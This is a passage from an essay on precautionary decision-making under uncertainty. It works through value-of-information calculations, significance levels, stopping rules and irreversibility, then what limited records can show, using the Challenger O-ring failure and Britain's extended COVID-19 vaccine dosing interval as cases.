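Now suppose scientists can study the hazard at a cost of 0.5. The study detects a real hazard 80 per cent of the time and gives a false positive 10 per cent of the time when there is no hazard. Out of 100 suspected hazards like this one, 20 would be real, and studies would detect 16 and miss 4. The other 80 would be harmless, but 8 would test positive.

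There would therefore be 24 positive results, 16 of them correct, so a positive result raises the probability that the hazard is real to 67 per cent. There would be 76 negative results, 4 of them wrong, so a negative result lowers it to about 5 per cent. Since the threshold is 10 per cent, people should take the precaution after a positive result and skip it after a negative one.

They must also decide what to do during the study. If they wait without protection, they expect to lose 0.2 × 10 = 2 units a year. If they take the precaution provisionally, they lose 1 unit a year. After a one-year study, nine years remain. There is a 24 per cent chance that they will keep the precaution for all nine, which adds 0.24 × 9 = 2.16 to the expected loss. There is also a 4 per cent chance that the study has missed a real hazard, which adds 0.04 × 90 = 3.6. The table gives the totals for this study and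 for a three-year one.

| Expected loss | Wait, one-year study | Act provisionally, one-year study | Wait, three-year study | Act provisionally, three-year study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the study | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Harm or precaution during the study | 2.00 | 1.00 | 6.00 | 3.00 |
| Precaution after a positive result | 2.16 | 2.16 | 1.68 | 1.68 |
| Harm after a mistaken negative result | 3.60 | 3.60 | 2.80 | 2.80 |
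| **Total** | **8.26** | **7.26** | **10.98** | **7.98** |

The one-year study is worth doing. Even people who go unprotected while they wait for it do better, at 8.26 units, than people who take the precaution for ten years without a study, at 10. People who take the precaution provisionally during the study do better still, and their advantage over those who wait unprotected grows by 1 unit for each extra year the study lasts. If the study takes more than about two years and three months, waiting unprotected is worse than taking the precaution for all ten years without a study. With provisional protection, the study is still worth doing even if it takes eight years.

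The argument for doing research is therefore separate from the argument for delaying protection until it is finished. In this example, the three-year study is worth doing, but people should be protected while it is under way.

The *value of information* is how much learning something before deciding reduces the expected loss. Without a study, the best choice has an expected loss of 10. The one-year study with provisional protection lowers this to 6.76 before adding the cost of the study, so the information is worth 3.24, more than six times what the study costs. With an instant study that never made mistakes, there would be only a 20 per cent chance of needing the precaution, which carries a loss of 10, so the expected loss would be 2. That study would be worth 8, the most any research on this hazard could be worth.

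All of this value comes from the chance that the result will change what people do. If the hazard's initial probability had been above one in three, even a negative result would have left it above the 10 per cent threshold, and people would have kept the precaution whatever the study found. If the initial probability had been below about 1.4 per cent, even a positive result would not have justified the precaution. Before agreeing to wait for a study, a decision-maker can therefore check whether any of its possible results would change the decision, because the study is no reason to wait if none would.

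Researchers and their funders often do not choose studies in this way. Grandjean, in *Science for precautionary decision-making*, a chapter in the second volume of the European Environment Agency's report, counted how often chemicals featured in 78 environmental journals between 2000 and 2009. Lead, whose dangers doctors had known for generations, featured in 8,926 articles. The US Environmental Protection Agency had listed thirteen important chemicals that lacked both adequate hazard data and information about exposure. These had 352 mentions between them, and five did not appear at all. Grandjean attributes this inertia partly to a scientific tradition that values replication.

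Some of the research on lead was useful, since Grandjean also notes that authorities have lowered nearly all exposure limits for hazardous substances as scientists found harm at lower levels. But a first competent study of a neglected chemical is more likely to change a decision than another study of lead, which is already known to be poisonous.

### Why 5 per cent is a poor rule for action

Rudner quotes a statistics textbook that says there is "nothing sacred" about the 5 per cent standard or the other usual significance levels, which became established through practice and have no rigid theoretical justification. The 5 per cent standard limits how often researchers will report a hazard when there is none. It doesn't account for how often they will miss a real one, how probable the hazard was to begin with, or how serious either mistake would be.

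Ignoring these things can have large consequences. Suppose regulators take the precaution during the one-year study and keep it afterwards only if the result is statistically significant. Suppose also that they can choose how strict the significance standard is, and that the study's errors follow a normal distribution.

| Accepted rate of false positives | Share of real hazards detected | Expected loss |
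|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 42% | 12.8 |
| 1 in 20 | 68% | 8.8 |
| 1 in 10 | 80% | 7.3 |
| 1 in 4 | 93% | 6.3 |

The usual 1-in-20 standard does worse than the looser ones, and a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 4 gives the lowest expected loss. Missing a real hazard would cause a loss of 90 units over the remaining nine years, while an unnecessary precaution would cause a loss of only 9, so it makes sense to accept many more false alarms. The 1-in-100 standard is so strict that the regulators would do better to keep the precaution permanently and skip the study.

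The right standard depends on the decision, as Rudner argued, so 1 in 4 is not a better general rule. If the precaution cost 5 units a year instead of 1, the best rate would be about 1 in 23, close to the convention.

Douglas makes the same point about animal studies of dioxin, where too many false positives lead to excessive regulation and too many false negatives to inadequate regulation. Larger studies would help, but a two-year cancer study of just 200 rats cost about $3 million in the 1990s. A study that size can miss an increase of one cancer per hundred animals, a rate that would be a disaster for regulators responsible for millions of people. The Dow study used 50 female rats at each dose. If the lowest dose caused that increase, there would be a 60 per cent chance of no extra cancers among those 50.

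Some researchers think the conventional standards are also wrong on average. The philosopher Carl Cranor, whom Douglas cites, argued in 1993 that they produce too many false negatives in the regulation of toxic substances, because he estimated that false negatives harm society more than false positives do. That may be true of chemicals in general but not of a particular one, so his argument supports comparing the harms of both errors in each case rather than adopting a new convention.

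### Stopping when the evidence is sufficient

Researchers do not have to fix the length of a study in advance. During the Second World War the statistician Abraham Wald developed *sequential testing*, which weapons inspectors used to avoid testing more items than necessary. After each observation, the inspectors calculated a likelihood ratio, the probability of all the results so far if the batch was faulty divided by their probability if it was sound. They stopped as soon as the ratio was high enough to judge the batch faulty or low enough to judge it sound.

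Wald showed how to set the two stopping points. If α is the accepted rate of false positives and β the accepted rate of missed faults, the inspectors reject the batch when the ratio reaches about (1 − β)/α and pass it when the ratio falls to about β/(1 − α). In between, they test another item. The study in the worked example had α = 0.1 and β = 0.2, which give stopping points of 8 and about 0.22. Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no other test between two such hypotheses with error rates as low needs fewer observations on average. The savings come mostly from clear cases, which the inspectors can settle quickly.

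The same reasoning can show when to repeat a whole study. In the example, a positive result raises the probability of a real hazard to 67 per cent. If a second, independent study of the same kind was then negative, the probability would still be 31 per cent, three times the threshold, so no single further study could justify dropping the precaution. Two negative results in a row would lower the probability to 9 per cent, just enough to justify dropping it.

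After a negative first result, on the other hand, the probability is 5 per cent, and a positive second study would raise it to 31 per cent, enough to justify bringing the precaution back. People could drop the precaution after the first study but should still carry out the second, which would reduce their expected loss over the remaining nine years from 4.7 to 3.0, including the study's cost. At least when a missed danger does so much more harm than a false alarm, officials should act on a single alarming finding and seek replication of a reassuring one, rather than the reverse.

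Clinical trials use stopping rules because continuing may harm the patients who receive the worse treatment. However, checking the results repeatedly makes a false positive more likely. If researchers apply the 5 per cent standard at five equally spaced points in a trial of a useless drug, they have about a 14 per cent chance of at least one false positive. Statisticians therefore set stricter standards for the early checks. Under one common scheme with five checks, the trial stops at the first check only if chance would produce such a striking result no more than about five times in a million. At the last check, the threshold is about 4 per cent. An independent committee usually examines the results so that the researchers running the trial do not see them.

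Stopping rules can also require less evidence of harm than of benefit. The Women's Health Initiative, a US research programme, gave either combined hormone therapy or a placebo to 16,608 postmenopausal women. Its planners accepted a 2.5 per cent chance of wrongly stopping for benefit, but a 5 per cent chance of wrongly stopping because of breast cancer. In 2002 the monitoring committee recommended ending the trial after an average of 5.2 years, instead of the planned 8.5, because the breast cancer results had crossed the boundary for harm and the overall risks exceeded the benefits. Women who took the hormones had about eight more cases of invasive breast cancer per 10,000 women each year than those on the placebo.

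Stopping a trial early also has drawbacks. Researchers learn less about effects that take years to appear, and trials stopped early for benefit tend to exaggerate it, because a lucky run of results is more likely to cross the boundary for stopping. The Women's Health Initiative partly addressed this by continuing to follow the women after they stopped taking the hormones.

Regulators could use stopping rules in the same way. If they state before a study begins which results will lead them to impose or lift a measure, anyone who dislikes the outcome will find it harder to ask for more proof. The tobacco companies that demanded "scientific proof" never had to specify what would satisfy them.

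### Decisions that cannot be undone

Provisional action did best in the worked example because people could drop the precaution at no further cost and scientists could keep learning while it was in force. Neither is always possible. For example, a power company cannot recover the money it has spent on a scrubber, a device that removes sulphur from smoke. If starting the precaution in the example meant paying for all ten years, provisional action would cost 10, the same as permanent action, and waiting for the one-year study would become the best choice at 8.26. Waiting for the three-year study would cost 10.98, which is still worse than acting at once.

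The comparison is the same if the precaution prevents learning, for instance because scientists can detect the harm only by observing people exposed to the hazard. Waiting then means leaving people exposed to find out whether the hazard harms them. A small trial may be a better option. If one-tenth of the population remained exposed for a year, and a study of that group was just as informative, the expected loss would be 7.36, almost as low as with ordinary provisional action. This calculation leaves out whether those people agreed to take part, which matters a great deal.

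Sometimes the hazard itself is irreversible. Suppose the probability of harm from a suspected product is 8 per cent, which is below the threshold, but the product would be impossible to recall, so releasing it would commit everyone to all ten years of any harm. Releasing it has an expected loss of 8, and banning it permanently has an expected loss of 10. Someone who compared only these two figures would release it. But banning it for one year, carrying out the study and then deciding has an expected loss of 4.34. If people could recall the product, allowing it during the study would be slightly better, at 4.14, so the temporary ban is justified only because the release would be permanent.

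Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, proved that planners who replace uncertain quantities with their averages will generally make irreversible choices too often, even if they don't particularly dislike risk. Henry's example was a proposed ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. Arrow and Fisher, in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), reached a similar conclusion about development that permanently damages the environment, and found that efficient policy will generally place some restrictions on such development.

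Economists call the benefit of keeping such a choice open its *quasi-option value*. The OECD defines this as the value of the information that people gain by delaying an irreversible commitment. In the example of the unrecallable product, a one-year ban without a study would have an expected loss of 8.2, slightly worse than immediate release. With a study, the expected loss would be 3.84 before adding the study's cost. The quasi-option value is the difference, 4.36. It comes entirely from what people expect to learn, so a delay without research has none, which is a good reason to be suspicious of a moratorium with no research plan. Hanemann (1989) showed in *Information and the concept of option value* that, when the choice is between full development and none, quasi-option value cannot exceed the value of information in the decision as a whole.

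Quasi-option value can also be a reason to delay a precaution. The money companies spend on controlling pollution is often an irreversible investment, a kind that economists such as Robert Pindyck and Charles Kolstad have studied. In 1995 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change described this problem for greenhouse gases. Cutting emissions quickly might force companies to scrap equipment that later proved harmless enough to keep, but cutting them slowly might mean faster cuts later, which would also force companies to scrap equipment early.

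In the worked example, the probability of harm that justifies acting before the study ends depends on which choices can be reversed. If both the precaution and the release are reversible, people should take the precaution during the study when the probability of harm is above 10 per cent. If the precaution is irreversible and a one-year study is available, they should wait for the study unless the probability is above about 25 per cent. If the release is irreversible, they should ban the product during the study when the probability is above about 3 per cent.

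### When does expecting to learn favour caution?

Governments often have to decide how much of a substance that may be harmful people can use or emit. When the damage may grow with the total amount, it is harder than in a yes-or-no decision to tell whether the prospect of better information justifies more caution now. *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty* (Epstein, 1980) provides a general test. Research tends to make people more confident either that a substance is harmful or that it is harmless. People should use less now if a wider spread of possible future beliefs lowers, on average, the future benefit of using one more unit today, and more if it raises that benefit.

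Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, applied this test to a product that people consume in two periods and that may turn out to be toxic in the second. They compared two societies with the same initial beliefs about the danger, only one of which expects scientific findings between the periods. People who expect findings know they can later match their consumption to the danger, which makes them better off on average and gives them less reason to hold back now. But their later exposure will also vary more, depending on the findings, and cautious people prepare for a more variable future by consuming less in the present.

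Which effect is stronger depends on how people value consumption. If *v*(*x*) is the value of consuming an amount *x*, economists measure risk aversion as *A* = −*v*″/*v*′ and prudence, the tendency to save more when the future is riskier, as *P* = −*v*‴/*v*″. Gollier and his co-authors proved that, for small risks and for hazards with two possible levels of severity, the prospect of better information justifies more caution now if and only if *P* is greater than 2*A*.

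This is a demanding condition. Economists often assume that *v*′(*x*) = *x*^(−γ), where γ measures how strongly people dislike risks to a given share of their consumption. Then *A* = γ/*x* and *P* = (γ + 1)/*x*, so *P* exceeds 2*A* only if γ is less than 1. Published estimates of γ range from 0.1 to 100. In a simulation by Gollier and colleagues with γ at 0.5, the prospect of learning more reduced today's consumption from 10 units to 4. It increased today's consumption with γ at 2 and made no difference with γ at 1. The result for γ at 1 may explain why several climate models that assumed this value found that future learning hardly affected the best policy today.

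Irreversibility strengthens the case for caution in this model. If people cannot remove the substance faster than it naturally decays, consuming less now leaves them more freedom to respond to bad news. In the simulation with γ at 0.5, irreversibility reduced consumption further, to less than 2 units. With γ at 2, the two effects opposed each other, and the result depended on how much people expected to learn.

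Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, argue that the case for keeping options open is stronger than these results suggest. They point out that passing Epstein's test is sufficient to justify more caution, but not necessary. The disagreement is partly about scope, because Gollier and colleagues were looking for a condition that guarantees more caution for every possible improvement in information, and caution may be justified in a particular case without that guarantee. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* offers a condition that is easier to apply: people should preserve their options if having more of them makes new information more valuable.

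Officials cannot confidently measure γ for a whole society, but they can usually tell which of their actions they could reverse. In the 1976 swine flu decision, they could not take back a vaccine once people had received it. Storing the vaccine, as one adviser suggested, would have kept the choice open. How useful that would have been depended on how quickly they could have vaccinated people if the virus had reappeared.

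## What can a limited record show about untried conditions?

An action threshold is useful only to people who can estimate the probability of harm. They usually have to estimate it from past experience, which may be brief and may come from milder conditions than the ones they now face. The space shuttles had flown 24 times without losing a crew when NASA launched *Challenger* on an unusually cold morning in January 1986. The launch killed seven people. In December 2020 British officials decided to give COVID-19 vaccine doses much further apart than the main Pfizer trial had tested, and the longer interval probably saved thousands of lives.

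### What a clean record proves

Suppose people have tried something *n* times without a failure, and that the trials were independent and took place under the same conditions. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Statisticians usually take as an upper bound the rate that would produce a clean record only 5 per cent of the time:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

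The 3 in this rule comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the rule in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* to surgeons who read reports of operations without complications, if the report covers more than 30 patients. A surgeon who has done 60 operations without a death has grounds to rule out a death rate above 5 per cent, but not one of 4 per cent.

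For the shuttle's 24 flights, the rule gives an upper bound of 12.5 per cent and the exact formula gives 11.7 per cent. The record was therefore compatible with losing about one shuttle in every nine launches. (*Challenger* itself had made only nine of the 24 flights, but all the shuttles used the same type of booster rocket, so the whole programme's record is the relevant one.)

The bound is the highest rate consistent with the record, and using it as an estimate can lead to serious errors. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining several such bounds makes the result even more pessimistic. Suppose a machine has ten essential parts and each has passed 300 tests. The bound for each part is 1 per cent, so adding them suggests that the machine might fail nearly 10 per cent of the time. But if it failed that often, there would be practically no chance of all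 ten parts passing all their tests. The correct bound for the whole machine is still 1 per cent.

*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* recommends being "candid" rather than "conservative", by combining the clean record with everything else people know. For the shuttle, the obvious source was the history of other rockets. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the presidential commission on the Challenger accident, described this history in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the commission's 1986 report. A range safety officer, Louis Ullian, had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, or about 1 in 25. Many of these were early flights of new designs, so Feynman suggested a failure rate of 1 in 50 for a mature rocket, and perhaps a little under 1 in 100 with special care.

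Each shuttle had two boosters. If each booster failed on average once in 50 flights, about one launch in 25 would end in a booster failure, and NASA would still have had a 38 per cent chance of getting through 24 launches without one. So the clean record was no reason to think that the shuttle's boosters were any better than ordinary rockets.

### One in 100 or one in 100,000?

Feynman found that working engineers at NASA put the chance of losing a shuttle on a flight at roughly 1 in 100, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. At the managers' rate, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

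The 24 flights did little to settle this. A record with no losses was almost certain if the managers were right, but it also had a 79 per cent chance if the engineers were right. Someone who first thought the two figures equally likely should have ended up only 56 per cent confident in the managers' figure. By the 3/*n* rule, NASA would have needed about 300,000 flights without a loss to establish a rate of 1 in 100,000, which would take more than 800 years of daily launches. A single loss was far more informative, because it was a thousand times as likely at the engineers' rate as at the managers'. NASA eventually flew 135 shuttle missions and lost two, or about 1 in 68.

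NASA officials had objected to Ullian's figures because they came from rockets without crews. They wrote that the probability of success for a vehicle with a crew "is necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether they meant that it was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

The record was also less clean than it looked. Each booster was built in segments, and two rubber O-rings at each joint, a primary and a backup, were meant to keep hot gas from escaping. NASA recovered the boosters from the sea after every flight but one, when they sank, so engineers could inspect the joints from 23 flights. They found damaged O-rings on seven. Nobody had died on any of these flights, so they all counted as successes.

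Managers even found some of the damage reassuring. On one flight, hot gas had eroded an O-ring to a depth of one-third of its radius. In tests, a ring failed only when cut a full radius deep, so they claimed "a safety factor of three". Feynman compared this to calling a new bridge three times as strong as it needed to be because the expected load had cracked a beam only a third of the way through. The rings were not designed to erode at all, and nobody understood why some eroded more than others.

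The managers had calculated that erosion would never exceed 0.090 inches, but on a flight in April 1985, gas eroded a ring in one of the nozzle joints by 0.171 inches. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project for NASA, then made the problem a formal constraint on further launches. The Presidential Commission later found that he waived the constraint for six launches in a row.

If NASA had analysed the damage instead of counting the flights that returned safely, it would have had seven events to learn from. Engineers can compare seven damaged flights with sixteen undamaged ones to find out which conditions make damage likely. They cannot make such a comparison from flight outcomes alone, because all 24 flights succeeded.

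### Why testing cannot establish very low failure rates

Two papers published in 1993 showed how little testing can prove about systems that must almost never fail. Both concerned the software that flies aircraft, for which a common target is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. By the 3/*n* rule, a computer would have to run without failure for three billion hours, or about 340,000 years, to demonstrate this. A thousand copies running at once would still need more than three centuries. If engineers corrected a fault during the test, they would strictly have to start again, because a correction can introduce new faults.

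Ricky Butler and George Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, examined a popular shortcut in which several teams write the same program separately and the aircraft follows the majority answer. Suppose there are three programs and each is wrong once in 10,000 cases. If their errors are independent, at least two will be wrong together only about once in 33 million cases, and engineers can calculate this without testing any program that many times. But experiments had found that separate teams tend to make mistakes on the same difficult inputs. Butler and Finelli argued that showing the errors were independent enough would take as much testing as engineers had hoped to avoid.

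In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini considered a program known only to have run for some length of time without failing. On a standard assumption about prior ignorance, it has about an even chance of running for the same length of time again without failing. A year without failure therefore gives about an even chance of another, which is far short of the target of one failure in a billion hours. They accepted that good design methods and experience with similar programs could justify more confidence, but not enough to reach that target, so they urged designers to limit how far safety depends on software.

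These results concern what people can know before a system enters service, and some systems may well be as reliable as their makers hope. Airlines fly tens of millions of hours a year, so they eventually collect evidence that no test programme could. Testing works well for modest targets. For example, 30,000 hours without failure are enough to rule out a failure rate above 1 in 10,000 hours. The same arithmetic applies to test miles for driverless cars and to safety tests of AI models.

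All of these calculations assume that the tests resemble the conditions of use, a point Littlewood and Strigini also stressed. A million hours of testing in calm air is poor evidence of how a system will perform in a storm. This mismatch is a more serious problem than too few hours of testing, because more tests of the wrong kind do not reduce it.

### The *Challenger* launch

On the afternoon of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, learned that the temperature at launch the next morning would be about 26°F (−3°C). The coldest O-rings on any earlier flight had been at 53°F (12°C), in January 1985. On that flight, hot gas had got past primary rings in both boosters and turned the grease a colour that the engineer Roger Boisjoly described as "jet black".

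Most later analyses assume that *Challenger*'s joints were at 31°F at launch. The 23 earlier flights with data had launched at between 53°F and 81°F, so *Challenger* launched 22 degrees below a range only 28 degrees wide. None of the 24 earlier flights had launched in such cold, so they put no upper bound on the failure rate at that temperature.

In a teleconference that evening, Thiokol's engineers recommended not launching below 53°F. According to testimony to the Presidential Commission, Mulloy objected that they were inventing a new launch rule the night before a launch, after 24 successful flights without it, and that the rule might prevent NASA from launching until April. His colleague George Hardy was "appalled" by the recommendation, but said he would not launch against the company's advice. Someone pointed out that gas had also got past a ring on a flight at 75°F. Six months earlier,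 Boisjoly had warned his employer of a possible "catastrophe of the highest order", but when NASA's managers asked him to quantify his concerns, he could not.

Thiokol's staff then asked for a five-minute break to confer, which lasted about thirty minutes. Boisjoly and another engineer, Arnold Thompson, kept arguing against the launch. A senior executive told Robert Lund, the vice-president of engineering, to "take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat". The company's managers reversed the recommendation. The officials with final authority over the launch never heard about the dispute, and the Presidential Commission thought it highly unlikely that they would have launched if they had known about it.

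Lund later explained that he was used to proving to NASA that a booster was ready to fly, but that evening he found himself trying to prove that it was not. "We couldn't prove absolutely that that motor wouldn't work," he testified. Feynman pointed out at the hearing that this was impossible to prove, since rings had been damaged before and the joints had still held. Thiokol's engineers had reasonable grounds for concern, but they faced a standard close to proof beyond reasonable doubt.

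The shuttle broke up 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board. The Presidential Commission traced the accident to a failed joint in the right booster.

#### The missing flights

When the managers discussed whether temperature mattered, they compared only the seven flights with O-ring damage, which had taken place at 53, 57, 58, 63, 70, 70 and 75°F. These temperatures are spread across almost the whole range and show no obvious pattern. A pattern appears only when one adds the flights without damage.

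| O-ring temperature at launch | Flights with damaged joints | Flights without |
|---|---|---|
| 53–63°F | 4 | 0 |
| 66–81°F | 3 | 16 |

All four of the coldest flights had damage, compared with three of the 19 warmer ones. (The Presidential Commission counted 20 warmer flights, apparently including the one whose boosters sank.) If temperature had made no difference, the chance that all four would be among the seven damaged flights would have been only about 1 in 250. The evidence is a little weaker than that figure suggests, because analysts chose the dividing line between cold and warm flights after seeing the data, but the trend is hard to dismiss.

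Edward Tufte, a specialist in statistical graphics, blamed Thiokol's engineers for failing to draw a convincing chart. The Online Ethics Center's *Representation and Misrepresentation* disputes this because nobody could reasonably have expected them to draw one. The engineers had a few hours to prepare, and Thiokol and NASA had neglected the analysis for a year. Their recommendation also did not depend on finding a trend. Even if damage had been equally common at every temperature from 53°F to 81°F, nobody would have known what would happen at 31°F.

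#### What the data could have predicted

Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley, in *Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle* (1989), worked out what NASA could have learned from the 23 flights before the accident. They used logistic regression, which fits an S-shaped curve to the probability of damage, *p*, at temperature *t*:

*p*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*a* + *bt*))

The values of *a* and *b* that best fit the flights imply that about five of the six primary O-rings in these joints would be damaged at 31°F, though a 90 per cent interval runs from roughly one ring to nearly all six. Damage does not always lead to disaster, so Dalal and his colleagues also estimated how likely the later steps were. They put the probability of a catastrophic joint failure at 31°F at no less than 13 per cent. Waiting until the temperature reached 60°F would have reduced it to about 2 per cent.

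A separate analysis, *An Improved Critical Item Risk Assessment Procedure*, shows where the uncertainty comes from by dividing the path to disaster into four steps. The Committee on Shuttle Criticality Review and Hazard Analysis Audit produced it for the US National Research Council. At 31°F, a primary ring had a 95 per cent chance of eroding, with a 90 per cent interval of 50 to 100 per cent. On earlier flights, gas had got past about 29 per cent of eroded rings. The backup ring also eroded in two of the seven cases where gas got past.

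There were no data for the last step, the chance that an eroded backup ring would fail, because none had ever failed. If the chance was 25 per cent, the probability of losing the shuttle was between 1 and 12 per cent. In 1985 Boisjoly had said that if gas reached the backup ring in one of these joints, the outcome would be a "jump ball". If that means 50 per cent, the committee's formula gives a probability of losing the shuttle of about 2 to 22 per cent.

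Even these wide ranges depend on the choice of curve, because many curves fit equally well above 53°F but diverge below it, and fitting them to the data can't show which is right. *Examples and applications*, a chapter of an online statistics course, fits a similar curve and gets a 99.96 per cent chance of damage to at least one joint, but warns that the extrapolation is a serious problem. Maranzano and Krzysztofowicz (2008), in *Bayesian Reanalysis of the Challenger O‐Ring Data*, argue that logistic regression is inherently deficient for forecasts outside the range of the data. They replace it with a model that combines the flight data with engineers' judgement about how cold affects the rings.

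NASA could have made a good decision without resolving this. It had already called off a launch on 27 January because of crosswinds, so a delay of a day or two was routine. Waiting for warmer weather would have been worthwhile if it reduced the chance of disaster by just one percentage point and did less than a hundredth as much harm as losing seven people and a shuttle. Mulloy's objection is stronger against a permanent limit of 53°F, which might have stopped launches for months. But NASA could have applied the limit to that one launch and reviewed it after testing complete joints in the cold.

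### Britain's longer vaccine interval

Staying within the tested range is not always the safer course, although it would have saved *Challenger*'s crew. In December 2020 Britain had very little COVID-19 vaccine and a rapidly growing epidemic. On 30 December the government's vaccine advisers and the chief medical officers recommended giving the second dose of the Pfizer and AstraZeneca vaccines up to 12 weeks after the first, so that more people could have a first dose sooner. Some participants in AstraZeneca's trials had waited that long between doses. Participants in Pfizer's main trial had received their doses three weeks apart, so for that vaccine the new schedule was an extrapolation.

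Pfizer had reported that its vaccine was 52 per cent effective against symptomatic illness between the first and second doses. This figure included the first days after the injection, before anyone could have developed immunity. The advisers recalculated it for days 15 to 21 and got 89 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval from 52 to 97. They also knew that protection from many other vaccines does not disappear suddenly, and that a longer gap between doses often makes the second dose work better.

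Two doses were 95 per cent effective, so while doses were scarce, giving one dose each to twice as many people would protect more of them if a single dose was more than 47.5 per cent effective. A million doses would protect about 475,000 people if 500,000 received two each, but 890,000 if a million received one each and the advisers' estimate of 89 per cent was right. Even the bottom of their interval, 52 per cent, was above the threshold. The trial could not show whether protection from a single dose would stay above 47.5 per cent from week 3 to week 12.

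The US Food and Drug Administration objected to such changes on these grounds. On 4 January 2021 its commissioner, Stephen Hahn, and its head of vaccines, Peter Marks, called them "premature and not rooted solidly in the available evidence". They said 98 per cent of participants in Pfizer's trial had received both doses on schedule. The few who had only one dose were not followed long enough to show how long it protected them. Hahn and Marks also feared people would take more risks if they wrongly believed one dose protected them fully. Some virologists worried that large numbers of partly immune people would help resistant variants spread.

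The American officials were right about the trial, but the lack of evidence did not by itself favour the three-week schedule. Under that schedule, millions of people would have waited longer for any protection, and nobody doubted that unvaccinated people were at risk. The useful comparison was between giving many people one dose, with protection of uncertain duration, and giving half as many people two well-tested doses.

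The vaccination campaign soon supplied some of the missing evidence. Jamie Lopez Bernal and colleagues at Public Health England found that among people aged 70 and over in England, one dose of Pfizer's vaccine was about 61 per cent effective against symptomatic illness after four weeks, when protection levelled off, and about 80 per cent effective against hospital admission. The advisers' figure of 89 per cent had therefore been too high for older people, but their decision did not depend on it. Another British study found that among people over 80, peak antibody levels after the second dose were 3.5 times as high with a 12-week gap as with a 3-week one. T-cell responses, another part of the immune defence, were weaker with the longer gap.

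Conditions changed when the Delta variant spread through Britain in the spring of 2021. One dose of Pfizer's vaccine was only about 36 per cent effective against Delta, while two doses were 88 per cent effective, so one dose was now less than half as good as two. On 14 May the government shortened the gap between doses to eight weeks for people over 50 and others at high risk. By then it also had much more vaccine, so it no longer had to make the same trade-off.

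Natsuko Imai and colleagues estimated in 2023 that the longer interval had prevented about 58,000 hospital admissions and 10,100 deaths in England by September 2021. They used a mathematical model and had to assume how the epidemic would have developed with a three-week gap. The officials' reasoning would have been defensible even if protection had faded sooner, because doctors were already monitoring infections and could have brought second doses forward.

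### The extrapolator's circle

All such reasoning faces a problem that the philosopher Daniel Steel, in *Across the Boundaries* (2008), called the *extrapolator's circle*. To extrapolate from a studied case to an unstudied one, people need to know that the two are alike in the relevant ways. But if they knew enough about the new case to be sure of this, they would not need to extrapolate. For example, NASA could have been certain that a joint would hold at 31°F only by firing a booster at that temperature, which would have made the data from earlier flights unnecessary.

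Steel's answer is to compare mechanisms. Investigators first work out, step by step, how a cause produces its effect in the case they can study. They then check the new case only at the steps where it is most likely to differ. They can often skip the early steps, because a difference there should show up in the later ones. Steel developed the method largely for animal experiments, but it also works for machines. Investigators avoid the circle if they can examine the crucial step in the new conditions without reproducing everything else.

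In 1985, Thiokol tested how temperature affected the O-rings in its booster joints. When a booster ignited, the pressure pushed the metal parts of each joint slightly apart, and the O-rings had to spring back quickly enough to fill the gap. Cold makes rubber stiffer, which could slow them. In the laboratory, engineers squeezed a ring between metal plates and then moved the plates apart. At 100°F the ring stayed in contact with the metal. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had still not regained contact after ten minutes, when the engineers stopped the test. They expected the backup ring to seal reliably only in the first 0.17 seconds after ignition. The test gave them a reason to expect trouble below 53°F without risking a crew or relying on extrapolation.

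The test was not decisive. Mulloy cited two others in which a full-sized ring had sealed at 30°F, though in a test device rather than an actual joint. The Presidential Commission later concluded that before the accident neither NASA nor Thiokol fully understood how the joint sealed.

In *Problems with using mechanisms to solve the problem of extrapolation* (2013), Jeremy Howick, Paul Glasziou and Jeffrey Aronson argue that knowledge of mechanisms is often incomplete, that laboratory findings may not hold outside the laboratory, and that mechanisms can behave in unexpected ways. In the 1980s many doctors gave heart-attack survivors drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, because these often precede sudden death. The drugs did suppress them, but in a trial that researchers partly stopped in 1989, patients who took either of two such drugs were more than twice as likely to die as those who took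 a placebo.

Donal Khosrowi, in *Extrapolation of causal effects* (2019), doubts that Steel's method and others like it escape the circle. To predict the size of an effect in a new setting, investigators may need to know so much about that setting that they could work out the answer directly. This objection is strong when someone needs a precise figure, but matters less when they only need to know which side of an action threshold they are on. Thiokol's laboratory test could not have shown whether the chance of disaster was 2 per cent or 20, but either figure would have justified waiting for warmer weather.

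### Checking an extrapolation

These cases suggest some checks for any claim that past experience shows something to be safe or dangerous in new conditions. The simplest is to count only the trials that took place in comparable conditions. If there were none, a long record elsewhere cannot establish an upper limit on the risk, and the case for safety has to rest on an argument for why the new conditions make no difference. It also helps to ask how far the new conditions lie outside the tested range, relative to the width of that range.

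The reader should also find out which cases are missing from the record. A list of failures should be compared with a matching list of successes, some of which may be near misses that deserve a separate count. People who died, left a job or dropped out of a trial may also be missing, as sick workers were when inspectors examined Britain's asbestos factories.

Someone who believes that the old results will carry over to new conditions should be able to name the step in the mechanism most likely to change, and say whether anyone has tested it in those conditions. One good test of that step may be more useful than many further trials in the old conditions.

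When a forecast comes from a statistical model, a reader can ask whether another model that fits the existing data equally well would change the decision. Even the low end of the British advisers' range favoured single doses, so their decision did not depend on their best estimate. It was less secure against the possibility that immunity would drop suddenly after the third week, which no calculation from the trial could rule out.

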